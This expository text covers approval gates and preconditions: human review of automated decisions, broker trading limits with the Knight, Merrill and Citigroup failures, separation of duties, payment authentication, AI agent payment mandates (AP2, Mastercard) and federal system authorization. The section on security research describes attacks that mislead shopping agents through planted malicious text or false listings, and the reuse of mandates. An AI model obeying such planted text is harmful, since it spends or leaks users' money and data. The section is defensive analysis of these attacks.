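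In practice, reviewers may not read the file at all. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), writing for ProPublica, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said its system helped to speed up payment for routine procedures. The claims were for treatment that patients had already received, so the denials did not delay care. But under a rule requiring a doctor's sign-off, all of these denials would have counted as reviewed.

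Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, normally asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests. The company was introducing a feature that replaces most of the requests with automatic checks, so it had a reason to stress the figure. The rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands may have been harmless, but it does explain approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they nearly always approve them.

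Experienced users seem to rely less on approving an agent's actions in advance and more on interrupting it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This may be sensible for a programmer's assistant, because many of its changes are easy to reverse. But the user steps in only after the agent has started to act, so this kind of supervision is not a precondition.

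### Making the reviewer look

The simplest fix is to have the gate refuse any approval that arrives within, say, two minutes of the reviewer opening the file. There is some evidence that delay helps. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making 199 people think before accepting an AI's advice, including making them wait for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, but they didn't eliminate it. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. An impatient official can defeat a timer by opening many files at once and doing something else until the time has passed.

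Recorded reasons are harder to fake, at least if software doesn't write them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people made fewer errors in a flight simulation when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. But requiring more work for one answer can bias the decision. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check AI suggestions and required some of them to correct any errors they flagged. Those required to make corrections were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A form that requires reasons only when an official disagrees with the software may have the same effect, so the agency should ask for reasons whichever way the official decides.

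Planted test cases address a different problem, which is that people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection afterwards. Airports similarly insert pictures of fake weapons into luggage scans. A benefits agency could put known errors among the real files and count how many its officials catch. The evidence comes from images and may not carry over fully to paperwork. But even if planted errors don't make officials more alert, the agency can use the results to judge how well its approval step catches mistakes.

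Independence matters most when a rule relies on two people. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false face matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 9%. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the figure stays at 30%, and the agency pays for a second reviewer without catching any more false matches.

If two reviewers see the same machine result, their mistakes are likely to be related. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated breast scans shown with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. It would therefore make sense to show the second reviewer the two photographs without the software's score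 or the first reviewer's answer.

The tax regulations show how easily an approval requirement can fail to ensure independent review. In one of their examples, a supervisor emails an agent to "add a section 6662(d) penalty if the math checks out". The agent checks the facts and proposes the penalty to the taxpayer. Because the agent proposed it first, the regulations treat the penalty as the agent's idea. The supervisor can then approve a penalty she suggested herself, which *Goldberg* would not allow in a welfare hearing.

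Ho and colleagues argue that agencies should measure whether a human or an automated system is more likely to deprive someone wrongly, and treat this measurement as part of due process. They point to the IRS, which evaluated its telephone help lines as it added machine assistance. The IRS could similarly have supervisors review a random sample of a few hundred automatic penalties before the notices go out. If the fault in the Walquists' notice affected many other returns, even a small sample would probably reveal it.

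## Automatic limits that stop a trade before it reaches the market

A trading program can place more than 1,000 orders a second, far too fast for anyone to approve one by one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, gave an example when it adopted a rule on this problem (SEC, 2010). A faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, averaging 300 shares at $20 a share, could send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes. A supervisor who spent one second on each order would need more than 33 hours to read them all.

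The Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading venue. It requires them to use software to check every order before it enters the market.

### What the broker must check

Before the rule, some brokers let customers trade under the broker's own market identifier, the code an exchange uses to identify whose order it has received. The orders could reach the exchange without passing through the broker's systems. Some brokers applied no checks at all, a practice known as "naked" access, and others accepted customers' assurances that they had their own checks. The broker was legally responsible for all of these trades but might not know about them.

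The rule bans naked access and requires the checks to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A hedge fund that could raise its own limit would be like Asha approving her own payment. According to the National Law Review, however, SEC staff said in 2014 that a broker may hand over some regulatory checks to a client that is also a broker, only if the client is better placed to do them and isn't trading for itself. Brokers may also use checking software from an independent supplier.

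The checks must be reasonably designed to prevent:

- orders that would take a customer over its credit limit, or the broker over a limit based on its own capital;
- orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier orders;
- orders in securities that the broker or customer may not trade;
- orders that have not met a legal requirement that has to come first.

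Short selling, or selling shares the seller doesn't own, is an example of the last kind. Before the sale, the broker must have borrowed the shares, arranged to borrow them, or have reasonable grounds to believe it can borrow them. For each short sale o, the rule is ¬sell(o) W locate(o), which has the same form as the *Goldberg* rule.

Every year the broker must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for that certification.

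### An order's route through the checks

The SEC leaves the limits and formulas to each broker. A simple version might look like this, with illustrative values for the price band and the time window:

```
to send order o for customer k:
    if any figure below is missing or out of date:      block
    if used(k) + value(o) > credit_limit(k):            block
    if used(firm) + value(o) > capital_limit:           block
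    if price(o) is over 5% away from the market price:  block
    if shares(o) > size_limit(stock):                   block
    if k sent an identical order in the last 10 sec:    block
    add value(o) to used(k) and used(firm)
    send o
```

Here used(k) is the value of everything customer k has bought or sold and still has open, plus the orders that are waiting in the market. Leaving out the waiting orders would let a customer send any number of them before the first one traded. (A real system would also recognise orders that reduce a position, which this version wrongly counts as using up more of the limit.)

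The software has to check each order and, if it passes, add it to the customer's total before checking the next. Suppose a customer has used $1.9 million of a $2 million limit and two $80,000 orders arrive together. Each fits under the limit by itself, but if the software checks the second before adding the first to the total, it will let both through and the customer will be $60,000 over the limit.

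These conditions are much better suited to automated checking than most of those in benefits law. Every check compares numbers that the broker already holds, such as the customer limits it set itself, or gets from a market feed in a fraction of a second. By contrast, Rosa's caseworker had to obtain payslips to find out when she earned her money, and someone had to judge what they proved. A wrongly blocked order also does less harm than a wrongly stopped benefit, since the customer can usually correct it and try again within seconds, although even a short delay can be expensive when prices are moving fast. The broker has a strong reason to make the checks work, because it may have to pay for the trades they miss.

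### Knight Capital: no limit between the router and the market

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a year after brokers had to start complying with the rule, it built up in 45 minutes positions that cost it more than $460 million. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

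Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer order into smaller "child" orders and send them to exchanges. SMARS still contained the code for Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg afterward.

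In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for handling retail orders on the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. The technician who installed it missed one of the eight SMARS servers. Nobody checked the installation, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

On the morning of 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The first went out at about 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

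When trading began, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop. Knight's engineers tried to fix the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which resulted in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per customer order.

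Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached SMARS, when there was nothing wrong with them. Knight also had a price limit that carried over to child orders, but it didn't apply to orders received before the market opened for the opening auction, which included these 212. A limit on the size of each child order probably wouldn't have helped either, because the average trade was only about 100 shares.

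The most precise check Knight lacked was a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had entered it. If a customer asks for 5,000 shares, the child orders should never buy more than 5,000 in total. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass that information to SMARS.

Knight also lacked a capital limit that could stop orders. Trades that its systems couldn't match to a customer order went into a holding account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit had no effect on SMARS. Senior staff could see the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen fell behind when trading was heavy and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them already. They also couldn't tell quickly where the positions were coming from, because the account collected trades from several sources.

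By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others, so its positions had grown by roughly $2.5 million a second on average. A firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped SMARS in under a minute if it had been linked to order entry. If the losses had grown in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million by then.

Ten months earlier, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could also send out mistaken orders.

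The yearly certificate didn't help either. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, without noticing that this didn't certify that it complied. Correct wording would probably have changed nothing, because Knight's reviewers had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but never considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

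### Merrill Lynch: limits too high to stop mistakes

Merrill Lynch had the kinds of limit that Knight lacked in SMARS, and its software enforced them before orders reached the market. But according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), Merrill had set many of them too high to be effective. For a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill set the limit on a single order at 5 million shares, about 63 days' trading. Some other limits were as high as 25 million shares, and Merrill cut these to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating.

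The SEC found that Merrill had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Markets Media's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million*, which reprints an announcement by the exchanges, describes one case from May 2013. With less than a minute of trading left, a Merrill trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares in Anadarko Petroleum. The trader worried that part of the order was stuck and entered another for 150,000 shares, to be sold aggressively. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent, and all trades at or below $87.56 were later undone.

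Merrill reviewed its controls periodically. SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* explains that the reviewers verified that the controls worked as expected but did not consider whether the limits were effective. For example, software with a 25-million-share limit would pass a test by blocking an order for 30 million shares, but the limit could still be useless.

A better test would be to run a year of the firm's past orders through a proposed limit, then count how many genuine orders the limit would have blocked and how many known mistakes it would have let through. Merrill had plenty of known mistakes to use, because it had asked exchanges more than 200 times to cancel trades as clearly erroneous.

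That test would also show where a size limit is unsuitable. In September 2012 a customer asked Merrill to buy or sell 200,000 shares in Tyco over the course of a day, and a trader accidentally sent the whole order for immediate execution. The price rose 4% in less than two seconds. The order size was correct, so a size limit low enough to catch the mistake would also have blocked the order the customer wanted. Merrill needed a limit on how much it sent to the market at once, relative to the stock's normal trading volume.

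Merrill paid the SEC $12.5 million and the exchanges $3 million, without admitting or denying the findings in either case.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one box

A hard block stops an action, while the person taking the action can dismiss a soft warning. Citigroup's London trading business used both, and one mistaken order on 2 May 2022 tested both. The main account is the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets.

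A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The software treated this as 58 million units of a share index priced at about $7,684 each and created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The trader checked the total before continuing, but the field they looked at relied on a price feed that was unavailable that morning. The software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

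A box then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, 65 of them were hard blocks. The trader dismissed the other 646 with one click. A last box showed that the remaining orders totaled $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

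| Control | Could the trader dismiss it? | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on each company's shares | No | $248bn | $196bn |
| 646 soft warnings | Yes | None | $196bn |
| Final confirmation | Yes | None | $196bn |
| Missing data and closed markets | No | $7bn | $189bn |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | No | $163bn | $24.6bn |

(The amounts don't add up exactly because the regulators rounded them.)

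The trader cancelled everything 14 minutes after placing the order, but Citigroup had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and a broad index of European shares briefly fell by just over 4%. The sales might have been much larger if the trading algorithm hadn't been designed to spread them over the day.

The trader could dismiss the limits that best fitted the trade. Citigroup had a soft limit of $100 million on the value of a whole basket, less than twice the intended size. It triggered, but because prices were missing, the warning showed only that the basket's value "cannot be found". The hard limit was $2 billion for each company's shares, and there was no hard limit on the basket. This is understandable, because a tight hard limit would block large genuine trades. But it meant that a person had to catch any mistake between the two levels, and that person had hundreds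 of warnings to read.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident. It would clearly have stopped a $444 billion order, but a $4 billion limit would still let through a basket almost 70 times larger than the trader intended. Citigroup added the $4 billion limit in London within two weeks and cut its limit for each company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million.

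Citigroup's software also suspended sales of a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff sensibly raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, but nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On the day of the mistake, the software suspended only eight orders under this limit. A temporary increase should expire automatically unless someone decides to keep it.

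Monitoring failed much as it had at Knight. The team that normally watched these trades was on leave, and its replacements did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, without following an order from one to the next, and had received repeated warnings about its trading controls. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million.

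### The European list

The SEC's rule mostly specifies what a broker's controls must achieve. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which applies to firms that trade by algorithm, lists the controls themselves. The UK kept its own version after Brexit. Firms must have price limits, maximum order values and volumes, and a cap on the messages they send to a market. They must also limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat. After a set number of executions, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This control is aimed at faults like Knight's, where each order looked normal and the problem was the repetition. Firms still choose most of the thresholds, so a European firm could repeat Merrill's mistake.

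The regulation also deals with the choice between hard blocks and soft warnings. A firm may override a blocked order only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk management staff must verify the override, and a designated person must authorise it. This waiver would let a firm set tighter hard limits without losing every unusual but genuine trade, but it takes time, which a trader with an urgent order won't welcome.

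Firms must also have a "kill function" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned. Citigroup's trader noticed something was wrong at 09:07 and needed several attempts before the cancellation went through at 09:10:30. A kill function limits the damage, but it isn't a precondition, because it works only after orders have left the firm and can't reverse completed trades.

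### When an AI agent places the order

In 2026 several US brokers began letting customers connect AI agents that trade for them. Robinhood started in May and reports that more than 150,000 customers have since opened accounts for this purpose, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Employee Share Plans*. Robinhood says it doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* reports that seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions in June about how the agency would police such trading, and gave him until 31 July to reply. *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes their letter as saying that agentic trading raises "serious questions" about matters including brokers' responsibilities and market integrity.

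Regulators had already described some of the risks in general terms. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that trading models might learn to profit from market stress and so act to make it more likely. In its annual oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned brokers that agents might act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended. Neither statement included new limits for orders that agents place.

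The Market Access Rule requires the broker whose identifier is on an order to check it, whether the order came from a person, a fixed formula or a language model. The checks can block an agent's order for 5 million shares without establishing why the agent wants them.

But these checks mainly protect the broker and the market. An agent that puts a customer's savings into one terrible stock may stay within every limit, so customers need separate protections. Finder's *What happens to your money* reports that Coinbase lets users cap the size of each trade and the total an agent can use. Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a separate account, which limits how much the customer can lose, and sends a notification for every trade. The same article describes Lobstar Wilde, a trading bot that tried to send a stranger a small cryptocurrency tip in February 2026 and sent everything it had, about $250,000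 by its own account. The bot's instructions included "make no mistakes", but a cap on each transfer, enforced outside the bot, would have kept the loss small.

Numerical limits are much less useful when the law depends on what someone knows. In an example from Mondaq, an executive tells an agent to keep her employer's shares below 25% of her £1 million portfolio, and she holds £250,000 of them. She then learns that the company is about to report bad results, and moves £200,000 of cash out of the portfolio. The shares now make up 31% of what is left, so the agent sells some. If she moved the cash to cause that sale, she may have committed insider dealing, even though the agent followed its instruction and every figure was correct. A gate could block the agent from selling until the company cleared her to trade, but someone at the company would still have to ask her what she knew.

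## Tying an approval to one payment

A broker's limits let through any order below them, even one nobody wanted. Companies often need a stricter precondition for paying suppliers, where someone must approve each payment and the approval applies only to that payment.

### One person enters, another releases

Asha's company used separation of duties. She entered payments and Ben approved them, so neither could pay out a large sum alone. David Clark and David Wilson formalized this practice in 1987, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military computer security at the time focused mostly on keeping secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that most businesses depend more on accurate records. A company can check its records by counting its stock or its money, as the University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains.

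In the Clark-Wilson model, nobody edits important records directly. Staff can only run approved programs, and someone must first certify that each program leaves the records valid if they were valid before. The system keeps a list of who may run which program on which records. For Asha's company it might contain two entries:

- (Asha, enter, payments)
- (Ben, release, payments)

The computer enforces the list, but a person has to certify that the list doesn't allow anyone to perform both parts of a sensitive transaction. The person who certifies a program is not allowed to run it, and every program writes to a log that users can add to but not change.

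The model also includes procedures that test whether the records are valid. Asha raised payment 43 from £12,000 to £92,000 after Ben had approved it, so a useful test would check that every approved payment still has the amount its approver saw. The program that let her change the amount would then fail certification, because it can turn valid records into invalid ones.

A fixed list is awkward in a small office where Asha and Ben cover for each other. Both need the right to enter and release payments, so the rule has to depend on each payment's history and stop whoever entered a payment from releasing it. Nash and Poland, of a British security firm, gave an example of a rule of this kind that mechanisms based on the US Defense Department's security criteria could not enforce alone. They also described a widely used commercial product that separated duties sensibly but met neither those criteria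 nor Clark and Wilson's rules. A payment system can therefore be well designed even if it fails the formal model. No version of the rule helps if Asha and Ben conspire, or if Ben has told Asha his password.

### Dynamic linking: a code for one amount and one payee

EU law gives people who pay online a similar protection. Banks must often require "strong customer authentication", which means at least two independent proofs of identity, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* also requires "dynamic linking". The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication must produce a code specific to both. Any change to either invalidates the code. The UK has kept the article in its own law, under the heading *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*.

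One way to build such a code is:

code = MAC(key, amount, payee, transaction number)

MAC stands for message authentication code, a short value that nobody can compute without the secret key and that changes if any of the inputs change.

Suppose Marta owes a plumber €480. Her banking app displays "€480.00 to Novak Plumbing", she confirms with her fingerprint, and the app computes the code. The bank computes it again from the payment order it received. The codes match, so the bank sends the money.

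Suppose malware on her laptop changes the order to €4,800 for a stranger's account after she has confirmed it. The bank computes the code from the new details, gets a different value and refuses the payment. This is the fix for payment 43, extended to cover the payee y: ¬release(p, a, y) W approve(p, a, y).

The European Banking Authority points out that the regulation doesn't prescribe a technical method, so the code need not come from the payer's own device. The payment details Marta sees matter more than where the code comes from. If malware alters the order before the app displays it, she will see €4,800 and an unfamiliar name, and her only protection is to notice the change. The code is also valid if a fraudster has persuaded her to pay him.

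The rule is looser when a company pays many suppliers in one batch. The code must then be specific to the total amount and to the payees. The European Banking Authority confirmed this in reply to a question about files containing thousands of account numbers. Under this rule, Asha could swap a €1,000 payment and a €9,000 payment between two approved suppliers without invalidating the code. A bank can prevent this by computing the code from the whole file.

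### What a shopper signs for an AI agent

Dynamic linking works only if the payer is there to see the amount and payee, but an AI shopping agent may buy something while its user is asleep. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, covers both situations with mandates, which are signed digital records of what the user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, released in April 2026, defines two types. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy. A payment mandate goes to the card network, the merchant's payment processor, and the wallet or other service that supplies the payment details.

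If the user is present, the merchant signs the final checkout, and she approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint, on a screen that no language model controls. Both mandates then contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, a short value that changes if any detail of the checkout changes. A payment mandate for one checkout therefore fails verification with any other. Like dynamic linking, this ties the approval to the amount and payee, but it also ties it to the items.

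If the user will be absent, she signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain her limits and the agent's public key. Later the agent chooses a purchase, writes "closed" mandates for it and signs them with its own key. (Older AP2 pages use the names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".) The merchant and the wallet can verify that the user's mandate names this agent's key and that the purchase is within her limits. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization* rules, a company that doesn't recognise one of the limits must treat it as unmet. The company can then bring the user back to approve the final purchase herself.

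In AP2, a valid "user" signature may come from the company that supplies the agent, which is allowed to sign with its own key once its app has obtained the user's consent. The merchant then knows only that this company vouches for the user.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) is a draft specification with a similar design. The user first receives a credential that lasts about a year. If she is present, she signs the final purchase with a key on her device, and the signature is valid for about 15 minutes. If she will be absent, she signs limits that last between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent then signs the final purchase, and its signature is valid for about five minutes. The agent sends the payment details to the network and the checkout to the merchant, with a matching value in each so that neither can be used with a different purchase.

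Advance consent and consent to an exact act differ in how many purchases one signature covers. Let S be the set of purchases a user has agreed to, each with an amount a and payee y:

∀a, y: ¬pay(a, y) W ∃S: (sign(S) ∧ (a, y) ∈ S)

No payment may happen until the user has signed a set S of payments that includes it. When she approves a final checkout, S has one member, but if she signs limits in advance, S contains every payment up to her maximum price at every seller on her list. Signing limits in advance also weakens separation of duties, because the agent both chooses the purchase and signs for it. Only the merchant and the payment companies can then block the purchase, and they can check only what the limits cover.

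### Two tickets under $200

Suppose Lena tells her agent to "buy two tickets under $200 when they go on sale". The agent must first turn this into limits, a step that Mastercard calls the decisive challenge for this kind of shopping. For example, she could mean $200 each or $200 for both. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks she wants before she signs, and Lena chooses $200 for both. The table uses limits from AP2's *Payment Mandate* and *Checkout Mandate* pages.

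| Term | What Lena signs in advance | What the agent fills in | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | The venue's box office | Nothing | Merchant and wallet |
| Items | Two tickets, "floor" or "balcony" | Two balcony tickets | Merchant |
| Price | At most $199.99 in total | $184, including fees | Wallet and card network |
| Card | One particular card | Nothing | Wallet and card network |
| Time | Valid until the day after sales open | The moment of purchase | Merchant and wallet |
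| View, refund terms | Nothing | Whatever the box office offers | Nobody |

If the agent tried to spend $210, the wallet would block the payment. A $184 purchase would pass every check, but one of the seats might be behind a pillar. AP2's standard limits identify items by product number, so they can't exclude that seat if the box office sells it under the same number as the others. Someone could define a new limit for the view, but a merchant that didn't support it would have to refuse the sale. In Mastercard's scheme, descriptions such as brand, colour and size are only informational.

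The merchant is also the one that checks Lena's limits on items, although it profits from the sale. The wallet and card network see the payment mandate, which doesn't describe the seats. Anyone who has both mandates can compare them in a dispute, but by then Lena has paid.

AP2's protection against buying twice is also weak. It relies on the shopping agent to follow a rule against reusing an open mandate until the agent has received a rejection for the previous purchase. The payment companies "may" reject overlapping purchases but don't have to. Relying on the agent is odd, because the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker. It also suggests a better arrangement, in which ordinary code checks each closed mandate before signing it, so the language model never controls the signing key.

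The same documentation defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. If Lena's app writes her $199.99 limit as 19999 and a wallet reads that as dollars, the limit becomes $19,999.

Finally, Lena may change her mind. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandate lasts an hour, but hers must last until the tickets go on sale. If her friend drops out in the meantime, she needs a way to cancel. AP2 recommends but does not require that agents provide a way to manage active mandates.

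AP2's designers answer that limits cap the damage even when the agent chooses badly. If the payment companies enforce the limits correctly and reject duplicates, Lena can lose at most $199.99, whatever her agent does.

### What security researchers have found

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2 and rates eight of them high. It concludes that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent, because an attacker can mislead the agent before anyone signs. For example, a false listing might lead Lena's agent to write the wrong concert into her mandate, and she might approve it without noticing.

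If Lena's list of sellers includes a marketplace, such as a ticket resale site, she may be agreeing to buy from any reseller on it. Aviv and colleagues note that one of these hidden sellers may control the item, the price and the facts needed in a dispute, while the mandate names only the marketplace.

The team demonstrated all eight high-rated threats on a test system it had built, because no complete public AP2 deployment was available. The demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not how many real shops would be vulnerable.

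The ratings also need care because they partly reflect how much an attack depends on agent features such as autonomy and tool use. The team averaged a score for that dependence with a conventional severity score, then multiplied by 0.97. Misleading the agent before signing scored (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2, just above the threshold of 7.0 for "high". Reusing a mandate had a higher conventional score of 8.9 but an agent score of only 4.0 when a single agent did it, so its final score was 6.3, or "medium". A bank deciding what to fix first should also look at the conventional score, since its customers lose the same money whether or not an attack depends on agent features.

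Aviv and colleagues report that earlier researchers had attacked version 0.1. By planting malicious text, Debi and colleagues changed a shopping agent's product rankings and leaked user data despite the signed mandates. Lan and colleagues found ways to reuse mandates or attach them to a different transaction. Version 0.2 added defences against reuse.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) compares the specifications of AP2 and three other protocols, including x402, in which Li and colleagues had already identified five attacks. It tests whether the security relations between the parts of a transaction hold from beginning to end. This kind of analysis is well suited to finding a mandate that can be reused, but it can't establish whether Lena wanted balcony seats.

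### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

Neither AP2 nor Mastercard's draft specifies who bears the loss. Both leave dispute resolution out of scope, although AP2 is meant to supply evidence that payment networks can use to assign liability. Who bears the loss therefore depends heavily on general payment and consumer law, and it is uncertain how courts will apply that law to AI agents.

In the United States, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. Use is unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Lena gave her agent authority to buy two tickets, so buying seats with a bad view probably wouldn't count as unauthorised use. Debit card rules also don't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or its access details to the person who made it, unless she had already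 told the bank that this person was no longer authorised. It is unclear whether software can be a "person" under this rule, but if it can't, a bank could argue that Lena made the payment herself. She would have a stronger case if an attacker had hijacked the agent.

The box office can probably hold her to the purchase too. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract isn't invalid just because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person.

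EU customers have somewhat more protection. A bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment, and its record that the card was used doesn't necessarily prove that the customer authorised it. Even if she did authorise a card payment, she can ask for a refund within eight weeks if she hadn't agreed to an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. That might help if her agent pays a surprising price, but €184 is hardly surprising if she set a limit of €200. Consumers can also usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but not a booking for a leisure event on a fixed date, such as a concert.

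Dynamic linking also complicates advance consent. If Lena lived in the EU and had seen only a maximum price, her bank would not have made her aware of the amount, and the agent's later signature would not change that. Some payments, including many small ones, are exempt from strong authentication, and payments that a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement can fall outside the requirement. Mastercard's draft contains no claim of compliance with EU payment law. If the box office publishes its prices beforehand, the safest approach is for Lena to approve a payment of exactly €184 to that seller and let the agent choose only when to buy.

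## Security authorization before a system may run

Before a US government agency switches on a computer system, a senior official must authorize the system as a whole, a decision known as an authorization to operate. This duty comes from Circular A-130, the White House policy on federal information that the Office of Management and Budget revised in 2016. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes computer security standards for the federal government, gives the detailed procedure in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*.

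### What the official signs

Suppose the agency that pays Rosa $600 a month wants an AI agent to follow up its computer matches. The agent would read payslips, work out what a person earned each month, and draft a notice for a caseworker to check and send. Before the agent can run, the agency must:

1. decide where the system begins and ends, so that everyone knows which servers, software and staff the authorization covers;
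2. categorize the system by the harm that could follow if someone leaked, altered or blocked its information;
3. select security controls from NIST's catalogue, such as limits on who can open payslips, and adapt them to the system;
4. assess whether the controls are in place, work as intended and are sufficient;
5. list the weaknesses it still has to fix;
6. get a decision from a named official who explicitly accepts the remaining risk.

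The official who authorizes a system can accept a weakness instead of having it fixed, so a signed authorization doesn't mean the system is secure. The IRS's *Authorization to Operate / Attestation of Security Assessment*, a template for the memo, has the official declare that she has reviewed the assessment results and finds the risk acceptable. The signed memo records who accepted the risk, in case an intruder later gets in.

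As a formula, the rule looks like the others:

∀s: ¬operate(s) W authorize(s)

But under this formula one signature would last forever, and a real authorization can end. NIST (2021) tells agencies that a system needs a valid authorization both to start operating and to continue. A closer version is:

∀s: □(operate(s) → valid(s))

Here valid(s) is true from the signature until the authorization expires or an official withdraws it. A gate can check a payment once, just before it is made, but a system keeps running, so the gate has to keep checking the authorization and must be able to switch the system off. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, tracks the security and compliance of all its systems in one tool, which may already hold the authorization records a gate would need.

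### When an authorization ends

An authorization has an end date, after which the agency needs a new one, unless the system is under the continuous arrangement described below. An official can rescind an authorization early if the agency breaks its terms, for example by failing to keep up its security monitoring. If an official reviews a running system and refuses to authorize it, NIST instructs that "all activity is halted".

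When a new official takes over, they must review the file and either sign for the risk personally or take further action, such as adding conditions. The official can't use those conditions to extend the authorization's existing end date.

Halting a system can hurt the people it serves. If Rosa's agency stops the agent, its caseworkers go back to reading payslips themselves, but if it stops the system that sends out the monthly payments, nobody gets paid. An official whose payment system is about to lose its authorization therefore has a strong reason to reauthorize it quickly, and NIST allows a reauthorization to involve only updating the documents on a few specific problems.

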